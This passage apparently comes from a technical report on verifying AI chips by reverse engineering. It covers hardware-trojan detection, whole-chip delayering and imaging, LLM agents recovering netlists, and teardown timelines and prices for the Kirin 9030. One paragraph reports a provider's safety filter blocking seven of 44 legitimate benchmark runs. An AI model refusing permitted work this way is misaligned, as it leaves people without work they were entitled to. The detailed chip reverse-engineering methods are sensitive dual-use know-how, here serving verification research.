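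A dirty patch also leaves a gap in the inspection, because inspectors cannot tell whether the cells underneath match the design file. They can fill the gap by checking the same place on another die. Dust will have fallen elsewhere on that die, but a change in the masks (the templates a fab uses to print chips) appears in the same place on every die. Inspectors would therefore want at least two samples of each product.

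How many alarms inspectors must check individually depends on the violation. If a fab added whole processor cores, the comparison would show thousands of mismatches side by side, and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms. If it disabled a built-in limit by changing a few cells, the real alarms would look much like the false ones. The Bochum test resembled the second case, with ten changes scattered across each chip, so its three misses are a poor guide to how often a laboratory would overlook a large, undeclared block of circuitry.

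The researchers expected better results from microscopes designed for imaging chips, clean rooms to keep out dust, and machine learning to cope with poor images. Becker told COMPAMED that a better microscope would cost several million dollars. He considered the method too complex and expensive to use without a concrete suspicion. An inspection regime that used it routinely would have to accept that expense.

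### Improvements since 2023

Puschner and colleagues released their images, altered design files and software because so few public case studies covered the whole process. Such releases are still unusual. Karadağ and colleagues tested the 30 sets of software and data published with the papers in their review and could reproduce the main results from only seven. Researchers have used the Bochum release to test directly whether better software would have caught the missed changes.

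In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same images with a method based on via positions. The original software used the first cell it found of each type as the reference. The new method samples 50 cells of a type and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, so that dirt or noise on one cell does not spoil the reference. It then flags a cell if another type fits clearly better than the type named in the design file. The method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the team had missed in 2023.

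False alarms for replaced cells fell on two of the chips, from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm. They rose slightly at 40 nm, from 11 to 16, and at 65 nm from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the old and new methods together, since they fail for different reasons. If the 17 alarms over filler cells remained, the new method's false-alarm rate at 28 nm would be about 74,000 per billion cells. At that rate, the large die would produce 90,000 false alarms, and reviewing them at ten seconds each would take six weeks instead of 21.

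The better result needed more computing. The 28 nm chip took about 24 hours on a laptop, including 20 to find the vias, and another two to four hours of manual review. Finding the vias on an 800 mm² die at the same rate would take one laptop almost two years, but a laboratory could divide the tiles among hundreds of computers. The manual check of the reference cells would take only slightly longer than on the small chip, because it depends on the number of cell types, typically a few hundred.

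Dorschel and colleagues are less hopeful about better microscopes than the 2023 team was. They looked for pairs of cells that have different functions but the same vias in the same places. They found five such pairs in the 28 nm library, one each at 90 and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm. Cells at 28 nm were also more alike on average. Sharper images from the back would not distinguish two cells whose vias match exactly. The random swaps in the 2023 test were evidently easier to see, but someone who knew the library could choose a swap that this kind of inspection would miss. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse at newer nodes, although a single 28 nm library is weak evidence for a trend.

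Designers could avoid the problem by not using the nine cell types in those five pairs. When the researchers barred them from a 28 nm processor design, its area, timing and power each worsened by less than 0.05%. An agreement could require such a rule for new chips, but the rule would not help with designs already in production.

Machine learning has made some progress with noisy images. *DEEP-LENS* (Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) trained a model to turn SEM images of a chip's gate layer into clean layout drawings. The study then added shapes to the reference layout or deleted them to imitate differences between a chip and its file. The model detected about 91% of the shapes that were on the chip but missing from the file, and more than 97% of those that were only in the file. The images covered a square about 156 µm wide, or 0.2% of the die. *DEEP-LENS* says the process would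 scale to 7 nm and 2 nm chips, but tested it on one microprocessor, using images with pixels 23 nm wide.

Automatic comparison is difficult even for a manufacturer with full access to its own designs. In *A Step Toward Automation in Failure Analysis by FIB-SEM 3D Tomography*, Limbecker, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and at ZEISS tried five ways of comparing a three-dimensional electron-microscope image with the design data to locate a broken wire. None was reliable yet. Real structures differ from the drawn ones even where nothing is wrong, and the software has to ignore those differences without missing the defect. The most promising approach measured the shape and volume of each piece of wire, and the two halves of the broken wire stood out. But the engineers already knew what kind of fault they were looking for, which inspectors usually would not.

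## Removing and imaging the layers of a whole 10 nm chip

The Bochum team exposed a single layer of chips no larger than about 2 mm², and its newest chip was made at the 28 nm node. Full-chip extraction must also capture the wiring, so the laboratory has to expose every layer in turn across the whole die. In February 2025, DiBattista and colleagues described a method for doing this and showed results from a 10 nm chip. Four of the five work at Varioscale, a Californian developer of sample-preparation equipment, and the fifth works at the defence contractor L3Harris. They drew heavily on a US intelligence research programme, Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics (RAVEN), which focused on fully analysing 10 nm chips.

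DiBattista and colleagues do not report the total hours, cost or number of dies used, and they do not present a finished netlist. Their results are evidence that the physical steps can work at 10 nm, but a laboratory could not use them to quote a price or delivery date.

### Why the work starts from the back

A die is not flat. *Steps Toward Computational Guided Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits*, an earlier paper by Principe, Asadizanjani and colleagues, reports that a packaged die 775 µm thick sagged by 180 µm. Thinning it to 25 µm relaxed the silicon, but it still sagged by 125 µm. A tool that cut straight across such a die would destroy the shallow circuit in one place before reaching it in another.

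Varioscale's grinder therefore measures the shape and thickness of the die as it works and follows the curve. Principe and colleagues report that it can thin the silicon to within 1 to 2 µm of the transistors across a die 25 mm on each side, more than three quarters of the area of a large AI die. They also report that automated thinning succeeds more often than thinning by hand, but they give no success rate for either.

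For the 10 nm chip, DiBattista and colleagues ground the silicon to less than 5 µm. Xenon difluoride gas then removed the rest and stopped at the insulation between the transistors. The gas etched away the transistors too, since they are made of silicon. The laboratory has to inspect the doped regions with an SEM before the gas etch, because afterwards only the surrounding insulation shows where the transistors were.

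Starting from the back exposes the finest wiring first, while the surface is most even. From the front, technicians would have to remove all the thick upper layers to reach that wiring, and any unevenness would carry down. Principe and colleagues note that front-side work normally involves polishing down to about the fifth metal layer before technicians can use an ion beam.

An argon ion beam about 200 µm wide removed the remaining layers of the 10 nm chip. Such a beam normally wears away copper and insulator at different speeds, which leaves the surface uneven. DiBattista and colleagues added water vapour, which clings to the surface and evens out the speeds. They also measured the ultraviolet light produced where the beam strikes the chip. Metal and insulator give off different wavelengths, so a change in the signal shows when the beam has reached the next layer. The operator therefore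 does not have to stop and check the depth under a microscope.

DiBattista and colleagues don't say how fast the beam works, but the earlier paper gives times for an older ion-beam method. Principe and colleagues thinned an entire 65 nm server processor of 17 by 18 mm, then delayered a square of about 0.8 by 0.8 mm, or 0.2% of the die. Each layer took 7 to 10 minutes to remove. A large AI die contains 1,250 such squares:

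1,250 × 7 to 10 minutes ≈ 146 to 208 hours ≈ 6 to 9 days per layer

Removing 13 layers at that rate would take 11 to 16 weeks, compared with the 22 tool-days estimated earlier for imaging them with a multi-beam SEM. The layers of a 10 nm chip are thinner, and a purpose-built tool is probably faster. But if delayering took close to this long, a laboratory's multi-beam SEM would be idle for most of the year unless the laboratory also bought several delayering machines.

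### Readable wires and stubborn capacitors

At the lowest wiring level of the 10 nm chip, DiBattista and colleagues could see individual tungsten features in a block of memory. After the next removal step, the copper wires and vias were clear enough to align with the first image. The researchers conclude that the method can keep the surface flat to within nanometres over the full chip.

The largest image DiBattista and colleagues published covers 64 by 50 µm, about 1/250,000 of a large AI die. Most of the images show memory, where damage is easy to spot because the same small cell repeats. The deepest layer they show is the second copper level. They state that the process can continue through the rest of the stack, but they don't show the result.

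In the logic area, decoupling capacitors, which store electrical charge, wore away more slowly than their surroundings, so material from the layer above stayed behind and covered the features underneath. DiBattista and colleagues think that charge from the ion beam builds up in the capacitors and slows the removal. They expect a flood of electrons to neutralise the charge, but they report no test of this.

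These patches would be worse for fab verification than the dust in the Bochum images, because the capacitors are in the same place on every die and a second sample prepared the same way would have the same gap. A fab that knew the laboratory's method would also know which areas inspectors could not see.

The wires on the second copper level were intact, but some appeared brighter than others in the images. Conventional software finds wires with fixed rules, such as treating every pixel above a certain brightness as metal. DiBattista and colleagues call this approach "difficult if not impossible" on such images and report that machine learning looked much more promising in the programme's first attempts.

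### What a spoiled die costs

Delayering cannot be undone. Karadağ and colleagues conclude from their survey that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, partly because preparation errors can be irreversible. If a laboratory spoils a share *f* of its dies, each finished analysis uses 1/(1 − *f*) dies on average, or 1.25 dies when *f* is 20%.

The lost instrument time depends on when the die fails. If a successful analysis takes *T* tool-days, and the laboratory has done a share *s* of the work on a spoiled die before giving up on it, then:

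tool-days per finished die = *T* × (1 + *s* × *f* ÷ (1 − *f*))

The table applies this to the laboratory from the earlier example, which has 1,200 tool-days a year and needs 30 for each die. None of the sources gives a failure rate for whole dies at a recent node, so the values of *f* are assumptions.

| Share of dies spoiled (assumed) | Dies used per finished analysis | Finished per year if dies fail halfway | Finished per year if dies fail at the end |
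|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 38 | 36 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 36 | 32 |
| 50% | 2 | 27 | 20 |

Because one die has to survive every step, a small risk at each layer can produce a high overall failure rate. If each of 13 layers carried a 2% risk of ruining the die, 23% of dies would fail. At 5% per layer, 49% would fail.

If a die fails at the sixth layer, the laboratory can keep its images of the first five and take a second die down to the same depth without imaging those layers again. This saves most of the imaging time, because the four finest layers are reached first from the back and account for 14 of the 22 tool-days in the earlier multi-beam estimate. Technicians still have to repeat the delayering, and inspectors must assume that the two dies combined in the finished picture are alike.

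Inspectors also need spare samples. If 20% of dies are spoiled, collecting two dies of a product gives a 96% chance that at least one analysis succeeds. If 50% are spoiled, inspectors would need five dies for a 97% chance. If they could not return to the fab, they would have to collect the spares on the first visit.

### Lasers as a possible shortcut

A laser can remove material much faster than an ion beam. In *Rapid Chip Reverse Engineering Using Laser, FIB, and SEM*, Maniscalco, Choi and colleagues describe a method in which very short laser pulses cut down to just above the layer of interest and an ion beam polishes away the remaining material. They say the laser is "orders of magnitude faster" than the ion beam alone but give no times. Their main demonstration was a staircase of different depths cut into a test chip.

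The same University of Connecticut group has since tried the laser on an entire chip. *High-fidelity chip delayering using green (515 nm) femtosecond lasers* (Mohammadi Anaei, Maniscalco and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on an old microprocessor with three metal layers and gate-level features about 930 nm wide. The laser exposed the top metal layer cleanly. The next layer was about 1 µm further down, and the laser exposed it well in only two of the four types of region tested. In the other two, it sometimes removed part or all of that layer. The thinnest metal level in the 65 nm phone chip that Chipworks examined was 0.15 µm, so a 10 nm chip would require much finer control.

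A second study from the group used a much newer device, a package containing a 5 nm TSMC processor. In *Integrated femtosecond-laser workflow for decapsulation, delayering, and cross-sectioning*, Mohammadi Anaei, Maniscalco and colleagues (2026) removed the moulded plastic at 19.2 mm³ per minute, the memory dies at 0.96 and the package's copper layers at 0.54. They then cut a cross-section through the processor but left its layer-by-layer removal to future work.

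These rates would be fast enough for removing most of the material. At the rate for memory dies, which are mostly silicon, the laser could remove the 0.775 mm of silicon behind an 800 mm² die in about 11 hours. However, it left silicon surfaces with an average roughness of 3.2 µm, which is comparable to the depth of the whole circuit. For now, the laser speeds up opening the package and rough thinning, but an ion beam or polishing tool still has to expose the fine layers.

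### Joining millions of images

Once a layer is exposed and scanned, software has to join the images. *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits*, by Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues, describes the software that the research institute SRI International and Varioscale built for RAVEN. They estimate that scanning one layer of a 1 cm² die at 4 nm per pixel produces about a million images. A large AI die would produce 8 million per layer, or about 100 million for 13 layers.

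Ordinary stitching software looks for the same distinctive points in the overlap between two images, but a chip has few of them. Where many identical wires run side by side, two images can match almost as well when one is shifted by one wire. If nobody noticed the mistake, every wire crossing that seam would connect to its neighbour, and the netlist would be wrong. A larger overlap would help, but it would take longer to scan.

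Zhang and colleagues' software uses several methods to avoid such errors. It spreads its matching points evenly over the overlap, so that one noisy patch or repeated pattern cannot dominate. It also enhances the contrast so that polishing scratches can serve as landmarks. A multi-beam SEM records a group of images at once, so every image in one group should be displaced by the same amount from its neighbour in the next. The software accepts the displacement that most pairs share and corrects the rest. Finally, it adjusts the positions of thousands of images together to spread out the remaining errors.

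If the pairs don't agree, the software treats the capture as bad and signals the system to repeat it, which is possible only while the layer still exists. Zhang and colleagues therefore process images as the microscope records them, using a cabinet of processors beside the instrument. A laboratory that stitched the images later could discover a bad capture after removing the layer, and would then need another die. Zhang and colleagues give no processing times or error rates for a complete chip, and they acknowledge that the software still needs to be more robust.

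### Training software to recognise wires

Machine learning can cope with uneven brightness that fixed rules could not handle, but it needs example images with the wires already marked. Instead of marking them by hand for each new chip, inspectors could train the software on artificial images. Karadağ and colleagues describe studies that generated such images from layout files, which supply the correct answers automatically. This would suit fab verification well, because inspectors with a trusted design file could prepare much of the training data before the chip arrived.

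Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, started instead from 505 small SEM images of a real smart-card chip and used a slow but accurate program to mark the features. They trained one neural network to draw new layouts in the same style and a second to turn those layouts into realistic SEM images. They then used the networks to produce 5,000 artificial images whose features were already known, and trained the recognition software on them.

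On real images, the trained software scored 0.918 for overlap with the reference answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The same software trained on 350 real images scored 0.904, so the much larger training set brought only a small gain. Both results come from one simple chip and one set of microscope settings. The reference answers also came from software, which was 99% accurate on metal but only 86% accurate on polysilicon, the gate material. Lee and colleagues did not measure how many working hours the method saved.

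An overlap score is also a poor guide to how much correction the result will need. A gap a few pixels wide barely changes the score, but it can break a wire and alter the circuit. Karadağ and colleagues recommend counting electrically significant differences, such as broken or joined wires, and Lee and colleagues leave short circuits to future work. Until someone measures those errors on a recent chip, the hours analysts will spend on corrections remain unknown.

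Artificial images could also help keep chip designs secret. A chip's owner could train the recognition software in-house and give inspectors only the finished model. Lee and colleagues found no close copy of any real image among the artificial ones, so they argue that extracting the training data would not reveal the original circuit. Inspectors would still see the real chip under the microscope, so the method mainly protects designs from outside companies that develop or run the software.

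### From a netlist to an understood design

Automation has advanced fastest in the final stage, netlist analysis. Karadağ and colleagues, who finished collecting papers in December 2025, found many programs for individual steps but no reliable way to run the whole sequence automatically. The programs used different data formats and often depended on settings chosen by hand. Language-model agents, which can write and run their own tools, have since begun to connect the steps.

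*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on circuits they had not designed. One task supplied a specification and a circuit of 2,072 cells containing eight planted errors. To pass, an agent had to write a test that accepted the correct design and caught the faulty versions, and show how to trigger each error separately. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol passed three of five valid runs when it started from the netlist, with a median time of 25 minutes. When it started from a layout file without names or labels, it passed two of four and took 37 minutes. It wrote its own program to extract the netlist from the layout, which added only about 12 minutes.

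In a separate trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout of a small AI circuit of about 1,900 gates, built with an open 7 nm design kit. In under ten minutes, it produced a readable description of the circuit that matched the original's output in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

All these runs started from a clean computer file, so none of the agents had to deal with dust, missing patches or misread wires. The circuits were also tiny. An 800 mm² die at the density of the Bochum 28 nm chip would have about 600,000 times as many cells as the circuit in the ten-minute trial. Zhou and colleagues did not time human analysts on the same tasks, so they did not measure any saving in hours.

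Larger circuits require dividing the work. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) split a netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next state of a group of related registers. Separate agents rewrite the pieces as readable code, and a formal checker accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that the code behaves exactly like the original gates. Of 21 combinations of model and circuit, the method worked at least once in 17, while giving a model the whole netlist at once worked in six. With a low-cost model, the median cost was under a dollar.

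The final version recovered circuits of up to 4,909 gates, succeeding on the largest in one of four attempts. An earlier version recovered a processor of 20,794 gates in one of two attempts, at a median cost of about $25. At that price per gate, a billion gates would cost about $1.2 million. This estimate is very rough, because nobody has shown that the cost per gate or the success rate stays the same on circuits tens of thousands of times larger. An AI chip contains many copies of the same blocks, so analysts might need to recover only one copy of each and confirm that the others match.

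*RTLREX* (2026) presents a framework in which a language model chooses the analyses and revises its answer until a checker confirms that the answer matches the netlist. The framework recovered more of the test circuits than two earlier methods that did not use language models.

A formal proof catches the agent's mistakes but not imaging errors. If recognition software has joined two wires by accident, the checker will confirm that the readable code matches the faulty netlist. Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all programs for netlist analysis assume an error-free netlist, which laboratories rarely obtain from a real chip. Uncertainty about the cells' functions causes similar problems. When Efe and colleagues hid the functions of the cells in a circuit of only 43 gates, 379 possible interpretations remained after filtering by simulation. The 28 nm cells that look alike from the back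 could create similar ambiguity.

Agents may be more useful for checking the design file that a fab or its customer declares. That file is already clean, and inspectors must examine it for forbidden features before they compare it with the chip. The error-finding task in HWRE-Bench resembles this work, but its pass rates are too low for an inspector to rely on a single run. Of the 29 valid runs that failed, 26 missed at least one of the faulty versions in the hidden tests. Runs are cheap enough to repeat many times, but this helps less if the agents keep missing the same errors. In a related repair task, all ten imperfect runs missed one or both of the same two errors.

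Access to the models could also cause delays. The provider's safety filter stopped seven of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs on the error-finding task, although other runs with identical instructions went ahead. A verification laboratory would need an exemption from the provider or a model it could run on its own computers. Running its own model would also keep confidential chip designs inside the laboratory.

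## The Kirin 9030: how long commercial analysis takes and what it costs

Commercial laboratories routinely take new chips apart, and the dates on their reports show roughly how fast they work. The Kirin 9030, a phone processor, is a well-documented recent example. The Chinese company Huawei designed it, and SMIC, China's leading foundry (a fab that makes chips for other companies), manufactured it. Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which its competitors use to print their finest layers. Outsiders wanted to know how advanced SMIC's newest process was, but SMIC had published nothing that showed this.

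### Identifying the process in two weeks

Huawei unveiled the Mate 80 phones that contain the chip on 25 November 2025 (TechNode, *Huawei rolls out Mate 80 series featuring new Kirin 9030 chip*, 2025). TechInsights published its first report on the chip 13 days later, on 8 December (Reuters, *Huawei's latest handset uses improved China-made chip, report shows*, 2025). TechInsights found that SMIC used a process called N+3, an improved version of its 7 nm technology. A public summary, *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), followed on 11 December.

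Those 13 days probably include getting a phone to Canada. *The Implications of Huawei's Latest Mobile Chip for Semiconductor Manufacturing Process Advancements* dates the launch of the Mate 60 Pro, which used Huawei's earlier Kirin 9000s processor, to 29 August 2023. TechInsights analyst Hutcheson writes in *Huawei Strikes Back* that one of those phones reached the company's Ottawa offices less than a week after it became available in China. If the Mate 80 took about as long to arrive, the laboratory had perhaps a week to open the package, cut and measure the die, and write up the result.

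In 2023 the team stripped off the epoxy and recognised features on the die that were typical of SMIC's manufacturing. Laboratories have for decades used such features to identify where a chip was made. IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Detectives* (about 2000) describes how a Japanese company hired the Ottawa laboratory Semiconductor Insights to find out who was cloning its video game cartridges. Engineers cut cross-sections through the cloned chips, delayered them and compared them with similar devices in the laboratory's library. The shapes of the transistors, a skipped manufacturing step or even the font of a label can point to a particular fab, and in this case such clues led to the foundry responsible.

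A new verification laboratory would not have such a library, but its question would be easier. Inspectors who take a die from a fab already know who made it. They need to know whether its dimensions match the process the fab declared, and they could use the fab's own figures as the reference.

Without a declaration, even the name of a process is partly the laboratory's judgement. Hutcheson explains that TechInsights called the Kirin 9000s process N+2 because its standard cells were shorter and smaller than those of SMIC's earlier N+1. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*, by the French research company Yole Group, was more cautious. It confirmed that the chip differed from an older Kirin made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, but "assumed" that the process was N+2.

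### What the later reports covered

TechInsights kept publishing reports on the Kirin 9030 and its phone for more than eight months after the first one.

| Published | Days after the unveiling | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | 13 | Identification of the process |
| 18 December 2025 | 23 | Early teardown of the phone |
| 28 January 2026 | 64 | Floorplan of the die |
| 26 February 2026 | 93 | Detailed teardown of the phone |
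| 13 March 2026 | 108 | Process analysis |
| 24 March 2026 | 119 | Packaging |
| 27 August 2026 (probable) | 275 | Process flow analysis |

The last date is uncertain because TechInsights' page for the process flow analysis is undated. 台灣大紀元's *調研：華為最新晶片仍落後* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese edition of the *Epoch Times*, mentions that TechInsights released an analysis of the Kirin 9030 Pro on 27 August. The process flow report is the most likely candidate for that analysis. The Kirin 9030 Pro is the version in the most expensive Mate 80 models, and TechInsights took its samples from the Mate 80 Pro Max.

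For the first identification, TechInsights used cross-sections, SEM images and measured dimensions, and compared the chip's density with that of TSMC and Samsung chips. It concluded that N+3 is denser than N+2 but still well behind TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. A week later, in *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025), the company mostly described the phone's screen, cameras and battery, and said it was still analyzing the processor's full process and layout.

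The January report, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series Floorplan* (2026), covers the die's floorplan, which shows where the processor cores, memory and other large blocks are. A floorplan could provide a quick check in fab verification. Inspectors could count the cores on an AI die and compare the total with the declared number without tracing any wires, though they would miss a small change inside a core.

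In March, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) covered the structure and materials of the transistors, the contacts just above them and the wiring. TechInsights used SEMs, chemical measurements and transmission electron microscopes, which send electrons through a very thin slice of the chip and can show finer detail than an SEM. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026) described how the processor sits in its package.

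The process flow report covers manufacturing in the most detail. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, the laboratory measured the pitch (the distance from one to the next) of the fins, gates and wires at every wiring level, and worked out the complete set of masks and how SMIC had printed each layer. For the older chip, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* includes a spreadsheet of several hundred manufacturing steps, and *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow (Full) Analysis* adds a three-dimensional computer emulation of them. Analysts infer these steps from the finished structure. Such a report would suit an agreement that restricted lithography equipment, because it gives evidence of which machines a fab used.

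Process analysis needs only a few small areas of the die, so none of this is full-chip extraction. TechInsights is also selective in its regular reports on chip design. For its *Logic Subscriptions*, it analyses four sites in a chip's processor cores.

Die size therefore makes little difference to process analysis. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives an area of 122 mm² for the Kirin 9030S, a closely related chip. A large AI die has more than six times that area, but cutting and measuring a few sections of it should take about as long, or perhaps slightly longer if it has more wiring levels.

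Independent measurements can also confirm a process analysis. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a report from a second laboratory, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) put N+3's density level with that of TSMC's N6. This agrees with TechInsights' view that N+3 falls short of 5 nm.

### How much of that time was work

A publication date gives only an upper limit on turnaround, because the laboratory may have finished earlier and held the report back, or put the job aside for a product that more customers wanted. It also doesn't measure how much work the analysis took. Several technicians and instruments could have worked on the Kirin at once, so 13 calendar days could mean a few tool-days or several dozen.

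The phone teardowns suggest that commercial priorities matter a lot. TechInsights' *Summary* (2026) of its detailed Mate 80 Pro Max teardown appeared 93 days after the phone's unveiling. For Apple's iPhone 14, Yole Group's *Express Teardown & Deep-Dive Teardown Track* promised a quick report four days after the phone's release and a detailed one, with the die size and node of every chip, after three weeks. The two companies' reports differ in content, but it's hard to believe that the Mate 80 needed more than four times as much work.

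Simple photographs of a die can appear even faster. IT之家 reports that the analysis firm Kurnal Insights published pictures of the next Huawei processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 30 September 2026, a day before Huawei's launch event for the phones that use it. The pictures show two stacked dies of about 121 mm² each, one for logic and one for memory. A social media user concluded from the pictures that SMIC had made the logic die with N+3 and the memory die with N+2. That is plausible, but the pictures are much weaker evidence than measured cross-sections. Stacking would also make a full extraction harder, because technicians would have to separate the two dies and delayer both.

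In the questions and answers on its website, TechInsights says that a basic teardown of a chip may take weeks and that extracting its complete circuit can take "several months" (*Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*). This general estimate for prospective customers doesn't specify a node, die size or number of layers, and it may describe a small power chip better than an advanced processor. "Several months" is also compatible with the roughly nine months between the Mate 80's unveiling and the process flow report, although that report did not involve extracting the circuit.

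The estimates for a large AI die can be scaled down to see whether several months would be realistic for a chip the size of the Kirin. With 13 layers and the same mix of pixel sizes, a die of 122 mm² would take a single-beam SEM almost 13 years to image. A multi-beam SEM would take three or four days. Delayering at the rate that Principe and colleagues reported for an older ion-beam method would add 12 to 17 days:

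122 mm² ÷ 0.64 mm² × 7 to 10 minutes × 13 layers ≈ 290 to 410 hours

A laboratory with a multi-beam SEM could therefore finish the physical work in about three weeks if nothing went wrong. If the whole job took several months, most of that time would go to preparing the recipe, repeating spoiled layers, correcting the software's mistakes and interpreting the circuit, or to waiting. To finish in several months, a laboratory with only ordinary SEMs would need dozens of them or would have to accept much coarser images.

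### Reports that many customers share

Most public prices are for reports that a laboratory writes once and sells many times. Yole charged €1,500 for the quick iPhone 14 teardown and €5,490 for the detailed one, with discounts of up to 40% for customers who bought several reports of the same type. *Mobile phone, Teardown report campaign*, published in 2015 by the Japanese branch of TechInsights, offered two bundles of phone teardowns for $10,000 each. One bundle covered seven phones and the other eight, or less than $1,500 per phone, and some of the phones were already several years old.

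Subscriptions cost more but cover many products. In Japan, TechInsights has advertised a database of component costs for about 3 million yen a year, or roughly $20,000. It sells its Kirin analyses through its online platform without posting individual prices.

These prices are a poor guide to the cost of the work. Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move* reports that TechInsights has hundreds of customers, including chip companies, law firms and government agencies, who pay for annual subscriptions. If 50 customers bought a report at €5,490, the laboratory would receive about €275,000, so it could spend far more than €5,490 on the analysis and still make a profit.

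For the price of a subscription, a verification agency could learn which process SMIC used for the chip in a new phone on the open market, because other subscribers would pay most of the cost of the analysis. If inspectors took dies from a fab under a confidentiality agreement, the laboratory would have no right to sell the results to anyone else, so the agency would have to pay for the whole analysis.

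### Work for one customer

Government agencies can subscribe to TechInsights' platform or request custom analyses, and the company offers confidential services for sensitive projects. It does not list prices for custom or confidential work. A few rough cost figures come from patent disputes, where a company that suspects infringement often has to open a competitor's chip to prove it.

The law firm Finnegan (2019) warns that the analyses for a patent claim can cost tens of thousands of dollars or more, depending on the claim's wording. If the claim covers only "a gate structure", cross-sections and SEM images may be enough. If it also specifies how much phosphorus the gate contains, the laboratory may need secondary ion mass spectrometry, which knocks atoms out of a surface and measures their mass.

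Inspectors would face similar extra costs to look for doping changes that an SEM cannot detect. Mass spectrometry can measure doping in a selected area, but it destroys the spot it measures and would be far too slow to check every transistor on a large die.

Another law firm, Robins Kaplan, gives a similar estimate in *The Challenge of Proof in a Semiconductor Patent Case*, which discusses how thoroughly a patent owner must investigate before suing. The firm puts the cost of reverse-engineering a modern chip, just to file a complaint, at tens of thousands of dollars or possibly more. It also thinks complete reverse engineering may be impossible. That seems too pessimistic, given that TechInsights sells full circuit extraction and Fyrbiak and colleagues expect reverse engineering to succeed given enough resources. The firm was also considering what a court could reasonably demand of a plaintiff,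 and it gave no technical reason for its doubt.

Neither firm provides an invoice or ties its estimate to a particular chip. Patent owners also need evidence only about the features their patents cover. Tens of thousands of dollars is therefore a fair guide to the price of targeted analysis, but probably far too low for a whole advanced die.

### The missing price for full extraction

The only public prices for extracting a complete circuit seem to be those IEEE Spectrum collected around 2000, when the finest lines on chips were approaching 0.18 µm. A typical reverse-engineering project then cost $10,000 to $50,000, while a six-month full extraction could cost as much as $250,000, or nearly $500,000 at today's prices.

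Jan Bissey, who ran competitor analysis at the memory maker Micron, paid Chipworks much less, about $70,000 for a full schematic report. Bissey did not say which chips these reports covered. If they were memory chips, the lower price would make sense, because most of a memory chip is identical cells and an analyst has less circuitry to trace.

Bissey estimated that the same job would cost two or three times as much in-house, or $140,000 to $210,000. Chipworks had software that followed signals through the layers, while Bissey's team of six used coloured markers on sheets of acetate. A verification agency that built its own laboratory might also pay more per die until it had comparable software and recipes. It could still prefer its own laboratory if the parties to an agreement did not trust a commercial one with their designs.

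Adjusting the old prices for inflation would not give a reliable price for analyzing an AI chip. Pixels 25 nm wide were fine enough for the 130 nm chip in Kimura and colleagues' example, and a 0.18 µm chip would need no better. At 2 to 4 nm, the same area contains about 40 to 160 times as many pixels. An AI chip also has more levels of wiring and vastly more transistors. But microscopes and recognition software have improved enormously, and language-model agents may make the final interpretation much cheaper. The typical duration has apparently changed little, from six months in IEEE Spectrum's example to the "several months" that TechInsights mentions now. Either the tools have improved as fast as the chips have grown more complex, or customers rarely order complete extraction of the largest chips.

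No laboratory appears to publish a price for fully extracting a leading-edge die, and no public contract or court record seems to contain one. A government could have paid for this through a confidential service without the price becoming known. Claims that full extraction is expensive are therefore based on prices from about 2000, lawyers' estimates for narrower work, and calculations of instrument time. These calculations vary widely. Single-beam SEM rental for imaging a large AI die came to about €74 million, but a multi-beam SEM would need only about 22 tool-days.

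This evidence shows that the work would cost far more than a €5,490 report, but not whether the price would be closer to $1 million or $10 million. A laboratory's quotation would settle that only if it specified the die's area and node, the number of layers and spare samples, and how many wrong connections the customer would accept in the netlist.

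## A new laboratory in Oregon and the worldwide supply of laboratories

SemiAnalysis, a US research firm best known for its chip industry newsletter, spent about 18 months building a laboratory to take chips apart. The SemiAnalysis Teardown Engineering & Evaluation Lab (STEEL) is in Hillsboro, Oregon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Its first public report, the Kirin 9030 study whose findings on SMIC's process matched those of TechInsights, came out on 14 June 2026.

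STEEL is the best recent evidence of how fast a newcomer can add capacity. The laboratory was earning money before its first report. STEEL Team and colleagues mention paid teardowns of datacenter chips, including an optical component built from stacked chips for a major customer of TSMC. Their Kirin report appeared 201 days after Huawei unveiled the Mate 80, compared with 108 days for TechInsights' process analysis and probably 275 for its process flow analysis. These figures are only upper limits on turnaround, and SemiAnalysis may have held its report back for the laboratory's public launch. Still, STEEL was less than two years old and working at roughly the pace of TechInsights, the market leader.

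### What the new laboratory can do

The Kirin report relied on photographs of the die and a small number of cross-sections viewed in a transmission electron microscope (TEM). The cross-sections cover only tiny areas, and the widest published section of the processor's wiring is 4.59 µm wide. STEEL Team and colleagues give the die's area as about 140 mm². If the die were square, it would be nearly 12 mm wide, about 2,600 times the width of that section.

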